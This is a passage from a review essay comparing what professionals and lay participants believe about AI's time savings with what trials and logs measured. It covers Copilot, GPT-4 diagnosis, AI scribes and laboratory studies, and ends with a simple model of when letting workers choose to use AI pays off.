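Since February, METR has relied on surveys and indirect evidence. In the survey that asked about salaries, the median estimate among 349 technical workers was that AI made them three times as fast. That would cut completion time by 67%, far more than any estimate in either trial. The survey respondents were different people from the trial participants, doing different work, mostly with newer tools, so the gap doesn't measure the respondents' error.

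When METR asked respondents about the value of their work instead of its speed, the median estimates fell to between 1.4 and 2 times. A researcher might use AI to spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would have taken a week by hand, but gain little from having it. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group. METR suspects that knowing about the first trial made them more realistic, though it may also have made them too cautious. METR could check public work from two of the seven people who claimed the largest gains, and is confident that both overstated their gains.

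Other evidence depends heavily on assumptions. METR (2026) analyzed how seven of its staff used Claude Code and estimated that they completed tasks with it between 1.5 and 13 times as fast, but the analysis's author believes the true effect on their productivity was substantially lower. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He infers that AI has more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, provided that a line of code is worth as much as before, but others at METR disagree.

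In November 2026, METR reported on an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considered these answers very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into them and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount. METR itself estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't easily check this figure because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

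## Other trials and records that compare belief with measured effect

Developers in METR's trial overestimated how much AI helped them, but programmers in a trial of an earlier coding tool underestimated how much time it saved them. In another trial, physicians did almost no better with a model's help, even though the model outscored them when it worked alone. Doctors who use AI to draft their notes seem to save some time, though probably less than many of them think.

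Few of these studies asked people to estimate the effect in the same units the researchers then measured. The rest compare a general feeling with a computer log, or infer what people believed from what they did. They are useful mainly for showing that the size and direction of the error vary.

### Programmers who may have underrated Copilot

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a May and June 2022 trial of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as a programmer typed. The researchers hired 95 freelance programmers, mostly from India and Pakistan, and randomly gave 45 of them access to the tool. Everyone had to write a simple web server in JavaScript and was timed until the program passed 12 automatic tests, which participants could see but not change. Pay ranged from $20 to $160 depending on speed, so participants, unlike METR's developers,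 had a strong reason to hurry.

Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, so the Copilot group took 56% less time (95% confidence interval, 21% to 89% less).

Afterwards, the Copilot users estimated, on average, that the tool had made them 35% faster. Peng and colleagues conclude that the users underestimated the benefit. That may be right, but the confidence interval around the measured 56% includes 35%. If the true saving were 35%, nearly a quarter of trials this size would still produce a result at least as far from it as 56% is.

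The units are also unclear. The paper describes the answers as estimates of productivity gains but compares them with a fall in completion time. Someone who becomes 35% more productive finishes a job in 26% less time, while finishing in 56% less time requires a productivity gain of roughly 126%. If the programmers were estimating productivity, they underestimated Copilot by much more than the paper reports.

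The researchers showed the control group, who had not used Copilot for the task, a one-minute demonstration video and asked how much the tool would have helped. Their average answer was 35%, the same as that of the programmers who had used Copilot for about an hour. The users may have been reporting a general impression of AI coding tools rather than anything they had noticed while working.

Their guess may also have been closer than the trial's result to Copilot's usual effect. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), every later study of a broader group of developers found a smaller gain. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) summarises several of these. In a trial with 96 Google developers, AI cut the time for a realistic task by 21%, though the effect was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for skill and familiarity. In randomised experiments with 4,867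 developers at three companies, Copilot increased the number of tasks completed each week by 26%, which would mean about 21% less time per task if developers worked the same hours.

Those developers were doing different work, so their results can't show how much time Copilot saved on the web server. But small trials can overstate an effect, and three of the four people who ran this one worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. Part of the programmers' apparent underestimate could exist only because the trial's figure for time saved was too high.

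### Physicians and a model that did better alone

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through difficult cases with or without GPT-4 (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Both groups could also use their normal resources, such as medical reference sites and Google. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

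The physicians had an hour to do as many of the six cases as they could. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose the most likely, and suggested what to do next. Graders who did not know which physicians had used GPT-4 scored the answers.

The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjusting for differences between cases and physicians, the estimated benefit was 2 percentage points, with an interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. The physicians consulted GPT-4 in all 22 surviving chat logs, but they seem to have benefited little from it.

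The gap between 76% and 92% looks like underuse, though there are other explanations. Underuse would be the opposite of the consultants' mistake on the brand case, where they accepted wrong answers from the same family of models.

One possibility is that the physicians received worse advice than the researchers did. The researchers had refined the prompt that produced the 92% score, while 16 of the 25 physicians in the GPT-4 group normally used such tools less than once a month or had never used them regularly. A physician who asks a poor question, gets a mediocre answer and largely ignores it has prompted badly but judged the answer reasonably well.

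The scoring also rewarded thoroughness. The best final diagnosis earned 2 points, while each of the three possible diagnoses could earn up to 5 for being plausible and having well-chosen evidence for and against it. A model can fill in every box in seconds, but the physicians spent about nine minutes on a typical case. Some of GPT-4's lead over physicians working without it may therefore have come from writing more complete answers. The size of that lead is also uncertain, with an interval of 2 to 30 points, because GPT-4 went through the six cases only three times.

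Goh and colleagues set out to measure scores, time and the accuracy of the final diagnosis, not what physicians expected from GPT-4. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists the explanations they proposed for the results, including poor prompting, clinging to a first impression and dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted it, and notes that the trial tested none of them.

A doctor could also trust AI too little on one case and too much on another. Suppose a radiologist and an AI system read the same chest X-ray. If they disagree, she might give the system's opinion too little weight. If they agree, she might treat the two readings as independent, although the same shadow may have misled both. Average scores like those in the diagnostic trial can't distinguish these two mistakes.

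Later work suggests that the result for diagnosis doesn't apply to all the work physicians do with a model. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial in which 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about how to manage five cases. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those with conventional resources alone. *From Tool to Teammate* follows up the idea that physicians lack skill at prompting. It reports another randomised trial, which tested a version of GPT-4 built with standing instructions for working through a diagnosis with a clinician. If physicians gain more from a redesigned tool, the original problem was at least partly the tool and not just their judgement of when to trust it.

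### Less time saved on notes than doctors thought

AI scribes listen to a medical appointment and draft the doctor's note. Doctors' beliefs about how much time the scribes save are easy to compare with measurements, because electronic record systems automatically log how long doctors spend writing notes.

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, with 238 physicians in 14 specialties. Some could use the scribe Nabla, some could use Microsoft's DAX, and the rest worked as usual. Nabla reduced the time physicians spent in notes by 9.5%, with an interval from about 2% to 17%. DAX reduced it by 1.7%, which could easily be chance.

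Like METR's first trial, this one measured the effect of being allowed to use AI. The physicians used their scribe in about a third of visits, and about 15% of the physicians never used it. If Nabla made no difference to the remaining visits, a 9.5% overall time saving implies a saving of roughly 30% in visits where physicians used it. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports a similar figure of 28%, or 73 seconds per patient, from the records of an emergency department. Scribe use there was not randomized, so doctors might have chosen patients whose notes were easier to write.

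The difference between 9.5% and 30% could mislead a doctor about how much time a scribe saves her. Suppose she sees 20 patients a day and normally spends five minutes on each note. She uses the scribe for seven of them and saves a minute and a half each time. She can correctly say that it cuts her time on those notes by 30%, but it saves her only about 10 of the 100 minutes she would normally spend on notes that day. If she remembers only the visits where she used it, she will overestimate its effect on her day.

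Marketing can raise expectations further. Lobentanzer notes that Microsoft advertised an average saving of five minutes per encounter for DAX. Doctors in several of these studies spent about that long on a whole note before they had a scribe, though Microsoft's figure may also cover other work.

Lobentanzer also describes a study that compared 252 physicians' impressions with their logs. About 86.5% thought a scribe had reduced their documentation time, but those who thought so were no more likely than the others to show a reduction in the logs.

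Unlike METR's developers, most of these physicians were probably right about the direction of the effect, since documentation time fell by about 30 seconds per scheduled hour for every 10-point increase in the percentage of visits with a scribe. For a doctor who used it in half of visits, that is about two and a half minutes an hour. But the physicians seem not to have known how much time they personally had saved. This means their beliefs didn't distinguish well between physicians who saved more time and those who saved less, but it doesn't show whether a physician could tell which of her own visits the scribe had helped with.

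A pilot in a single medical group suggests that doctors also overestimate how much time AI saves them. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians who used a scribe heavily spent 13.6 minutes less a day writing notes, according to the logs, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. Most clinicians surveyed said that it saved them hours a week. The survey covered time in the records system outside clinic hours and included everyone in the pilot, while the log analysis covered note-writing time for heavy users only. These differences may explain some of the discrepancy, but if the heavy users saved the most time, including everyone in the log analysis would probably have made it larger.

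Doctors who compare their work before and after adopting a new tool can misjudge its effect even if they remember both periods perfectly. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* cites records from 3,442 physicians. Time per note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes among those who used a digital scribe, but also from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes among colleagues who did not. A scribe user could accurately report that her notes took half a minute less. But if her notes would have sped up as much as her colleagues' without the scribe, it accounted for only about 12 seconds of that.

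AI scribes save much more documentation time in simulated appointments than in clinics. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, documentation took up 36.3% of a simulated appointment without a scribe and 11.2% with one, a reduction of 69%, though the appointments were not clearly shorter. Every participant in a simulation uses the tool as intended, whereas a doctor in a clinic may forget to switch it on, distrust it with a complicated patient or spend longer correcting the draft. Someone who has only seen a demonstration therefore has good reason to expect larger savings than those later measured in the clinic.

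### When feeling productive and working fast go together

Borg and colleagues' own experiment comes closest to showing that belief and measurement agree. In late 2024, they asked volunteers, nearly all of them professional developers, to add a feature to an unfamiliar recipe website written in Java. The 39 who worked with AI had a median completion time 31% shorter than the 37 who worked without it.

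Participants then rated their agreement with ten statements about the session, such as that they had been productive, made fast progress and enjoyed the task. The two groups' average ratings looked similar, although the six highest scores all came from AI users. A statistical model that accounted for Java skill and previous AI use estimated that habitual AI users felt considerably more productive with AI than they would have without it. It also estimated that AI saved them more than half their time, which is consistent with how they felt.

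But the agreement is loose, because nobody estimated how much time AI had saved. A developer who gained 10% and one who gained 60% could have given the same answer. The ratings also depended on things other than speed. More skilled developers felt less productive than beginners, though there was no sign that they worked more slowly. Perhaps they expected more of themselves. Borg and colleagues add that people who believe in AI may rate their sessions with it generously.

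Selection effects may also have biased the speed comparison, because only volunteers who already liked working with AI were asked to use it. About two thirds of those assigned to either group never submitted a working solution. When developers took breaks, the researchers mostly replaced the recorded time with the developer's own estimate, so some of the measured times are self-reported.

A second phase of the experiment tested whether AI-assisted code was harder for other developers to extend, which the first developers could not have noticed. The researchers randomly gave new developers either AI-assisted code or code written without AI, and asked them to extend it by hand. The new developers took a median of 136 minutes with the AI-assisted code and 173 with the other code, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI users don't seem to have gained speed by writing code that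 was harder to extend, at least on a small application. If they had, their belief that AI made them productive would have held only for their own time, not the team's.

Borg and colleagues also summarise a randomised trial of Copilot by Jenna Butler and others at a multinational company. In surveys and diaries, 84% of participants reported positive changes to their daily work, but activity logs showed no statistically significant difference between developers with and without the tool. The logs covered only 51 people, and most of the estimated differences were medium or large, so the trial may have been too small to confirm the changes developers reported.

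### What satisfied engineers say about time

Some professionals report only small time savings even when they like the tool. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey that asked engineers at the bank BNY Mellon how satisfied they were with Copilot and how much time it saved them each week. Of the 2,898 who answered at least one of these questions, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied. But around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week, which is under 2.5% of a 40-hour week.

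The bank's engineers reported a much smaller benefit from Copilot than technical workers reported from AI in METR's 2026 survey, where the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. The tools, jobs and questions differed, so the contrast doesn't show that either group was wrong, but it suggests that professionals don't always credit AI with very large gains. If Copilot helped the bank's engineers as much as it helped developers in the large company experiments, most of them underestimated it.

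Among the 2,754 engineers who answered both questions, the correlation between satisfaction and reported time savings was 0.34, so satisfaction accounts for roughly 12% of the variation in reported savings. Nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied although they reported saving no more than half an hour a week, while more than 100 who reported saving over two hours were neutral or dissatisfied.

The correlation shows that satisfaction is a poor guide even to what the same person thinks about time. Interviews with 11 of the bank's developers suggest why. For example, they valued not having to interrupt a colleague for help, and worried about losing expertise or their sense of owning the code. A developer could like or dislike Copilot for those reasons without expecting to finish any earlier. The answers about satisfaction and time are both self-reports, and Chen and colleagues could not get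 reliable usage data for all the engineers, so the correlation doesn't show how accurate either was.

In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed the same 95 engineers twice, six months apart. The engineers continued to say that AI made them more productive, and 82% said they spent less time writing code, but their reported mental effort and ability to concentrate got worse. This slightly weakens the idea that people mistake easier work for faster work, since these engineers still felt productive as the work became less comfortable. However, Vella and Blincoe deliberately left "productivity" undefined, so some engineers may have been thinking about output rather than time.

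### Typed characters and pull requests

Activity logs don't depend on users' memory or mood, but they don't directly measure time saved. In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined two years of logs from 800 users of JetBrains programming software. Half had used the company's AI assistant every month from April to October 2024, and half had never used it.

| | AI users, change per month | Non-users, change per month |
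|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| Deletions | +102 | +7.6 |
| Pastes from outside | +1 | +0.4 |
| Returns to the program from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 |

In a separate survey of 62 developers who used AI, 82% said it had increased their productivity. About half reported no change in how often they edited code or switched between tasks. Sergeyuk and colleagues suggest that AI changes people's work in ways they don't notice.

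This may be true, but the survey and the logs cover different people, so the 62 might have been right about themselves. The AI users in the logs were also more active in general, and the trends begin in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out and well before the period used to classify them as AI users. Keen programmers whose workload was already growing might have been more likely to adopt AI.

More typing is also hard to interpret. If an assistant writes half of a developer's code, she may type less while producing more. If it suggests an approach that fails, she may type a great deal and then delete it. Longer working hours would also raise the count. Sergeyuk and colleagues describe typed characters as capturing only one aspect of productivity.

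Pull requests, which several studies in the previous section counted, are closer to finished work but have a similar weakness. Suppose Copilot saves a developer four hours a week. Her pull request count will rise if she uses that time to do more work, but it will miss the saving if she goes home early. The count would also rise if she split one large change into three small ones, which saves no time. To measure time saved, a firm therefore needs to record the time spent and hold the work constant, which in practice means comparing randomly assigned tasks or people. According to *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), researchers still have no agreed measure of productivity with these tools.

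### Do familiarity, standards and feedback explain the pattern?

The table sets beliefs beside measurements, including those from METR's first trial for comparison. Minus signs mean less time.

| Professionals and tool | What they believed | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance programmers, Copilot | 35% faster | −56% |
| Open-source developers, mostly Cursor | −24% before, −20% after | +19% |
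| Physicians, GPT-4 for diagnosis | Not measured as an outcome | 2 points higher with GPT-4 |
| 252 physicians, AI scribe | 86.5% thought they saved time | Small saving, unrelated to who thought so |
| Clinicians in a pilot, AI scribe | Most said hours a week | −13.6 minutes a day for heavy users |
| Developers on a recipe website, various tools | Habitual AI users felt more productive | −31% at the median, not randomised |

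Familiarity with the work may explain some of these misjudgments. METR's developers knew their projects extremely well and overestimated AI's benefit, while the freelancers faced a new, self-contained exercise and may have underestimated it. Experts have less to gain from help and may not allow for that. Doctors are also very familiar with writing notes, and the pilot suggests that they overestimated the time they saved. But this explanation doesn't fit the diagnostic trial well, because those physicians were experienced too and apparently made too little use of GPT-4.

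The required standard of quality could matter for a similar reason. When people imagine the benefit of an AI draft, they may overlook the time it takes to check and correct it. The freelancers had much less checking to do because their work only had to pass 12 tests, whereas METR's developers had to satisfy demanding reviewers and doctors are responsible for what their notes say.

Quick feedback is a less convincing explanation. The freelancers could see immediately whether their code passed, but their average estimate was no different from that of people who had only watched a video. A programmer who sees that the code works still doesn't know how long it would have taken to write without Copilot.

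Only the first two rows come from randomised trials that both asked participants for a numerical estimate of the time saved and measured it. Those trials also differed in tool, year, pay, task length and where the programmers came from. With only two trials, any of these differences could explain a pattern in the results.

A simpler possibility is that people may have a general idea that AI saves about a quarter to a third of their time. The freelancers guessed 35%, whether or not they had used Copilot. METR's developers said 24% and then 20%, and the outside experts said 38% or 39%. These beliefs are fairly close together, but the measured effects range from a 56% saving to a 19% loss. People with this general idea would underestimate the saving on tasks where AI helps a lot and overestimate it where AI helps little or does harm. The direction of the error would then depend mostly on which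 task the researchers chose.

The bank's engineers reported much smaller savings, which doesn't fit this idea well, and the bank's survey has no measured effect to compare with their answers. A better test would give the same professionals both kinds of task, ask them to estimate the savings on each, and randomly decide when they could use AI. If their estimates barely changed while the measured savings varied widely, the main problem would be difficulty telling where AI helps more, rather than a general bias in its favour.

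## Laboratory experiments on why people mispredict AI's benefit

Most field trials compare beliefs with results on only one kind of work, so they can hardly test whether people apply the same rough estimate of AI's time savings to every task. In a laboratory experiment, researchers can give hundreds of people the same set of small tasks, ask for predictions about each one, and time every step.

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report three preregistered studies with 2,691 American adults. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so these were members of the public rather than professionals doing their own work.

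The 24 tasks came in pairs, one easier than the other. For example, participants had to add 27 and 56 or add seven numbers, name one Olympic medallist or five, and review a water bottle in one sentence or in five. Every task took less than five minutes without AI. People who used AI typed their questions to GPT-4o in a chat window on the same page.

### Predicted and actual time savings

In one study, 600 people read descriptions of tasks and predicted how long each would take them alone and with help, either from AI or from another participant. Yu and colleagues randomly assigned a separate sample of 1,001 people to do four tasks each, either without AI or with GPT-4o, which they had to prompt at least once per task. (The samples overlapped by 307 people.)

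The researchers define a "speedup illusion" with an inequality. For a task τ, t_H is the average time people take alone and t_A is the average time with AI. A hat marks the average prediction.

t̂_H(τ) − t̂_A(τ) > t_H(τ) − t_A(τ)

The illusion exists when people expect AI to save them more time than it does. Averaged over the tasks, people predicted that they would take 99.0 seconds alone and 43.3 with AI, a saving of 55.7 seconds. They actually took 93.7 and 86.2 seconds, a saving of only 7.5, which could be due to chance. Like METR's developers, they predicted their unaided time well, but the tasks took about twice as long with AI as they expected.

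AI added 10 seconds on the easy tasks. Assuming half of the completed tasks were easy, one can roughly reconstruct the rest from the paper's other averages.

| | Easy tasks | Difficult tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted seconds, alone | 69 | 129 |
| Predicted seconds, with AI | 31 | 56 |
| **Predicted change** | **−55%** | **−57%** |
| Actual seconds, alone | 60 | 127 |
| Actual seconds, with AI | 70 | 102 |
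| **Actual change** | **+17%** | **−20%** |

People expected AI to cut their time by a little over half for both easy and difficult tasks. This would happen if they applied one general belief about AI to every task.

People knew that AI was more useful for some tasks than others. When asked how they would prefer to work, they chose AI for 46% of the difficult tasks and 20% of the easy ones. But difficulty did not reliably predict whether AI would save time. AI added about 41 seconds to the difficult task of naming the colour made by mixing six others, and saved 23 seconds on the easy task of summarising a 50-word story. The largest savings were on longer pieces of writing, such as the five-sentence review (89 seconds). Overall, AI clearly sped up six tasks and slowed down five.

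Because Yu and colleagues compared different groups of people, they measured the average error rather than each person's. An average error of 48 seconds could mean that nearly everyone was too optimistic by about that much, or that half the people were right and the other half were far too optimistic. The researchers can't tell from this design which is true, and the two possibilities call for different remedies.

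### The time it takes to ask

The researchers split the time with AI into three parts:

t_A(τ) = t_P(τ) + t_M(τ) + t_R(τ)

Here t_P is the time spent writing the prompt, t_M is the time the model takes to respond, and t_R is the time spent reading and using the response. Prompting took 48.7 seconds on average and reading took 37.6. Those two figures add up to the whole time with AI, and the paper doesn't report generation time separately, so the wait was presumably either very short or counted in one of the other parts.

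The prediction of 43 seconds would have been nearly right if people had only needed to read the answer. Perhaps they imagined already having the answer and forgot the work of asking for it. Yu and colleagues similarly suggest that people predict too short a time because they don't vividly picture doing a task with AI. Nobody asked the participants what they had imagined, so this remains a guess.

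People were much less optimistic about help from a person. Those asked about handing the task to another participant, whom the researchers described as highly intelligent, expected to save only about 11 seconds. People may have allowed for the effort of explaining a task to someone else but not to a chatbot. The researchers didn't measure how much time a human helper would have saved, so we can't tell whether those predictions were more accurate.

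The time spent prompting matters so much here because the tasks were so short. Spending 49 seconds on a prompt can cancel any time saved on a one-minute task, but would hardly affect the much longer tasks in METR's first trial. If the developers in that trial misjudged AI's benefit for the same reason, they must have overlooked more time-consuming work, such as rewording prompts and repairing code.

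### Easier but barely faster

The developers in METR's study may have felt that AI saved time because it made their work easier. Yu and colleagues measured both time and effort, asking people to rate each task from 1 to 7 on questions such as how mentally demanding it was and how hard they had to work. AI made the tasks noticeably easier, lowering average effort from 2.36 to 1.74, but barely changed how long they took.

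This makes it more plausible that people mistake ease for speed, but the researchers didn't ask participants afterwards how long they thought each task had taken. The people who predicted large time savings had not yet done the tasks, so any such confusion would have to come from their earlier experience with AI.

People also overestimated how much effort AI would save, predicting a reduction of 0.90 points when the actual reduction was 0.62. Unlike their error about time, this one arose because they expected working alone to be harder than it was. They correctly predicted how much effort the tasks would take with AI. Someone could therefore turn to AI both because they underestimate how long it takes to use and because they overestimate how hard the task would be without it.

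According to the paper's summary, people often use AI when it saves neither time nor effort. The evidence about effort comes partly from a study in which people chose whether to use AI, and those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who didn't. But people may turn to AI for the tasks they find hardest, which would produce this result even if AI made those tasks easier. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more trustworthy, and it shows that AI reduced effort. Someone who uses AI on a simple task may therefore be wrong about how much time it saves but still get the reduction in effort they want.

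### Using AI more than they said they would

In the study where people could choose whether to use AI, 498 participants used it on 47% of tasks. People in the prediction sample said they would use it on only 33%. The gap was larger on easy tasks, where actual use was 38% and predicted use was 20%. Almost nobody said they would use AI to find a synonym for "enjoy", but 54% of those given the task did.

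Yu and colleagues conclude that people don't realise how much they use AI. That may be true, but they asked people how they would *prefer* to do the task, which isn't quite a forecast. The chat window was also directly below the answer box, and a single prompt counted as using AI, even if the person was only curious or wanted to check an answer. The result is better evidence that what people say they would delegate poorly predicts what they do when the tool is in front of them.

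People who were more positive about AI used it more often but didn't predict larger time savings. People who disliked hard thinking predicted larger savings, but there was no clear sign that they used AI more.

### Does using AI correct the error?

To test whether using AI teaches people how much time it saves, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned 592 people to begin with two tasks using AI, two tasks without it, or a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI.

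People who had begun with AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had begun by working alone. The researchers call this a carryover effect. People who had begun by working alone were no less likely to use AI than those who had begun with the questionnaire, so the difference seems to arise because using AI encourages people to keep using it.

At the end, people rated how strongly they agreed that the tasks were faster to do alone. Those who had started with AI agreed less, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. AI slowed people down on easy tasks on average, so experience with it seems to have made their judgement slightly worse.

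However, the researchers asked about speed only after the later tasks, when the people who had started with AI had also chosen to use it more often. They may have been defending that choice. Participants still generally agreed that working alone was faster, whereas people who had only read the task descriptions had predicted that AI would more than halve their time on easy tasks. The questions and the mix of tasks differed, but it is possible that doing the tasks corrected some of the error and that starting with AI only hindered this correction.

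The carryover effect and METR's finding of no clear learning effect over 30 to 50 hours of Cursor use are still evidence against the idea that practice alone will fix people's estimates. People in both studies could learn little from practice because they did each task only one way, and the laboratory participants also couldn't see the timer.

A single session can't show what happens over months of work. The participants had used AI on just two tasks, a few minutes earlier, and some of the effect may have been inertia. One person explained that they were "already using the chatbot". That inertia might disappear by the next morning or become a habit. A better test would follow professionals for several weeks and show a random half of them their own times on similar tasks with and without AI.

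### Judging a model from one answer

Experience with a model can also mislead people about what else it can do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people on Prolific how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed them how the model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such examples, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard AI tests, on subjects from law to mathematics.

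Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change people's estimates, so the researchers began to favour pairs that were more likely to. They also trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would change their estimates. Given one pair that caused a change and one that didn't, BERT ranked the first as more likely to do so about 81% of the time, so people evidently generalise in fairly consistent ways. As in the survey, BERT's predictions showed that a change was more likely after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

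The examples suggest that people judge a model much as they would judge a person. If it fails an easy question, they doubt that it can answer a hard one, but a correct answer to the easy question barely changes their expectations of the hard one. This is sensible with people, since someone who is good at one task tends to be good at others, but it can fail badly with a language model. Llama 2, a model from Meta, worked out which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps. People who saw its correct answer became more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, which it got wrong.

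Vafa and colleagues show that, for this reason, a more capable model can do worse in practice. For example, one model might be able to do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier for people. A user who recognises the first model's limits asks it 100 arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. A user who decides that the second model is good at mathematics asks it 100 questions of each of the three kinds and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The second model still gives more right answers, so whether it is worse depends on how much harm the wrong ones do.

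The evidence that this happens with real models is weaker. The researchers scored eight models on how well their answers matched people's expectations. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, for a user willing to rely on any answer they think is more than 50% likely to be right. For a user who needs to be 99% sure, it came last, but only narrowly, with 0.379 against a best score of 0.392. The scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions and have no margins of error, so the order could easily be due to chance. They also rely on BERT's estimates of what people would believe after seeing one answer. A professional who has seen thousands of answers in their own field may generalise better.

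In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI system's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't. People also seem to assume that AI makes choices the way they do. Participants in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) predicted what GPT-4o would choose in a series of decision problems, and their average predictions were closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

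### Overrated scores, with and without AI

People may also misjudge how well they did on a task after finishing it with AI. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test and had them consult ChatGPT on each one. On average, participants got 12.98 right but believed they had got 16.50.

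AI may not be the cause of this overconfidence, although Aalto University's press release about the research is titled *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. Fernandes and colleagues ran a second study of 452 people that included a group without AI, and offered both groups a bonus for estimating their scores accurately.

| Average out of 20 | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
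|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 13.31 | 9.71 | 3.60 |
| Own estimate | 17.13 | 13.62 | 3.51 |

Both groups overestimated their scores by nearly four questions, so the difference between their estimates almost exactly matched the difference between their real scores. This suggests that people overrated themselves rather than AI's contribution. The first study found more overconfidence than in an earlier sample of people without AI, but that sample came from a different experiment.

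Participants in the first study also estimated how they would have scored without ChatGPT. Their estimates implied that it had helped them answer about 4.9 more questions correctly. The actual gain was about 3.5, measured against the earlier sample's average score of 9.45. Participants somewhat overestimated the benefit, but they were right that ChatGPT helped, and their estimates were much more accurate than those of METR's developers.

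People were poor at telling which of their answers were right. They were more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one of their own about 62% of the time with AI and 61% without it, compared with 50% by guessing. AI users were more confident in both their right and wrong answers. Their checking also seems to have added little, since ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, slightly more than the people using it.

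People who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, told Aalto University that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". But the correlation was only about 0.2 in each study, which accounts for roughly 4% of the variation. People also rated their own literacy, so those who think highly of themselves may simply have given high estimates of both their literacy and their scores.

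AI might still damage self-assessment in other kinds of work. In *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, people made diagnostic decisions with different amounts of AI help, and confidence matched accuracy most closely among those who worked without it. Those decisions may resemble a doctor's work more than logic puzzles do.

People who overrate their own ability can also underuse AI. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) tested whether they rely less on AI even when it would do better. This could have happened with the logic questions, where people without AI believed they had answered 13.62 correctly, almost the same as ChatGPT's actual average. Even if they had known ChatGPT's score, they would have seen no reason to use it, although it would have beaten them by about four questions.

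## What the findings imply for letting professionals decide when to use AI

Letting workers decide when to use AI is worthwhile only if their judgement is good enough. How good it must be depends on how much AI helps with some tasks and how much it harms others.

### How often does a worker need to be right?

Let g be the number of minutes AI would really save on a task, with a minus sign if it would cost time. The worker can't see g, so she relies on an estimate:

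s = g + b + ε

Here b is her bias, which is the same on every task, and ε is noise, an error that varies from task to task. She uses AI whenever s is above zero.

Suppose she has ten tasks. AI would save 20 minutes on each of six and cost 45 minutes on each of the other four. If she uses it for everything, she loses 60 minutes. If she sorts the tasks perfectly, she saves 120. If she judges each task rightly with probability p, her average saving is

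120p − 180(1 − p) = 300p − 180

A worker who is right 60% of the time about when to use AI breaks even. One who is right 70% of the time saves 30 minutes, while one who guesses at random, and so is right 50% of the time, loses 30 minutes. Anyone who is right less than 60% of the time would do better not to use the tool at all.

Bias and noise lower p in different ways. The table shows the average minutes saved over the ten tasks, assuming noise follows a bell curve with the given standard deviation.

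| | No bias | Overestimates every saving by 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of 10 minutes | 117 | 64 |
| Noise of 60 minutes | 35 | 17 |

If the noisy optimist stopped overestimating how much time AI would save, her saving would rise from 17 minutes to 35. If she stayed just as optimistic but reduced the random error in her estimates to 10 minutes, it would rise to 64. But this depends on the size of the bias. If she overestimated every saving by 60 minutes, she would lose 48 minutes with the precise estimates and roughly break even with the noisy ones, because the precise estimates would lead her to make the same mistake more consistently.

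In the model, she also has to stick with her decision. If she could recognise bad output and give up on it after five minutes, she would lose only 20 minutes in total on the four unsuitable tasks, and using AI for everything would save 100 minutes. But many of the consultants on the brand case never recognised that the answer was wrong.

### Better AI and rare disasters

Let G be the total time AI could save on the tasks where it helps, L the total time it could add on the rest, and p the probability that a professional correctly judges whether AI will help with a given task. Choosing task by task saves time on average, compared with never using AI, when p is above L/(G + L).

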